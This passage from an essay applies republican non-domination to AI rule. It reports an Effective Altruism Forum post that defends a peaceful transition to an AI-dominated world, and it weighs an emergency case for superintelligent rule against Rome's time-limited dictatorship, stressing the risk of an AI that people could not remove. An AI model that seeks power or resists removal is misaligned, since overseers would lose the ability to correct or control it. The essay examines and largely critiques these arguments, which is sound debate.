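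Other writers would accept AI rule, or something close to it. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, defends a peaceful transition to a world dominated by AI. It says that individual people could still thrive, but its main reason is that nobody should deny freedom to a sophisticated mind merely because it isn't biological. Republicans could agree that such a mind, if it had the moral standing of a person, shouldn't live under anyone's arbitrary power, but that wouldn't give it a right to hold such power over others.

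The benefits of such rule are a more serious argument for it. If a superintelligence could end a plague that would otherwise kill billions, it would be hard to tell the dying that non-domination mattered more. The Romans faced a smaller version of this choice when they appointed a dictator in an emergency, for six months at most. Rost recalls that Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days. Rome could expect him to give up power because he was one man among many who knew the rules. If people couldn't remove a superintelligence after the plague, their decision would also bind children whom the plague had never threatened.
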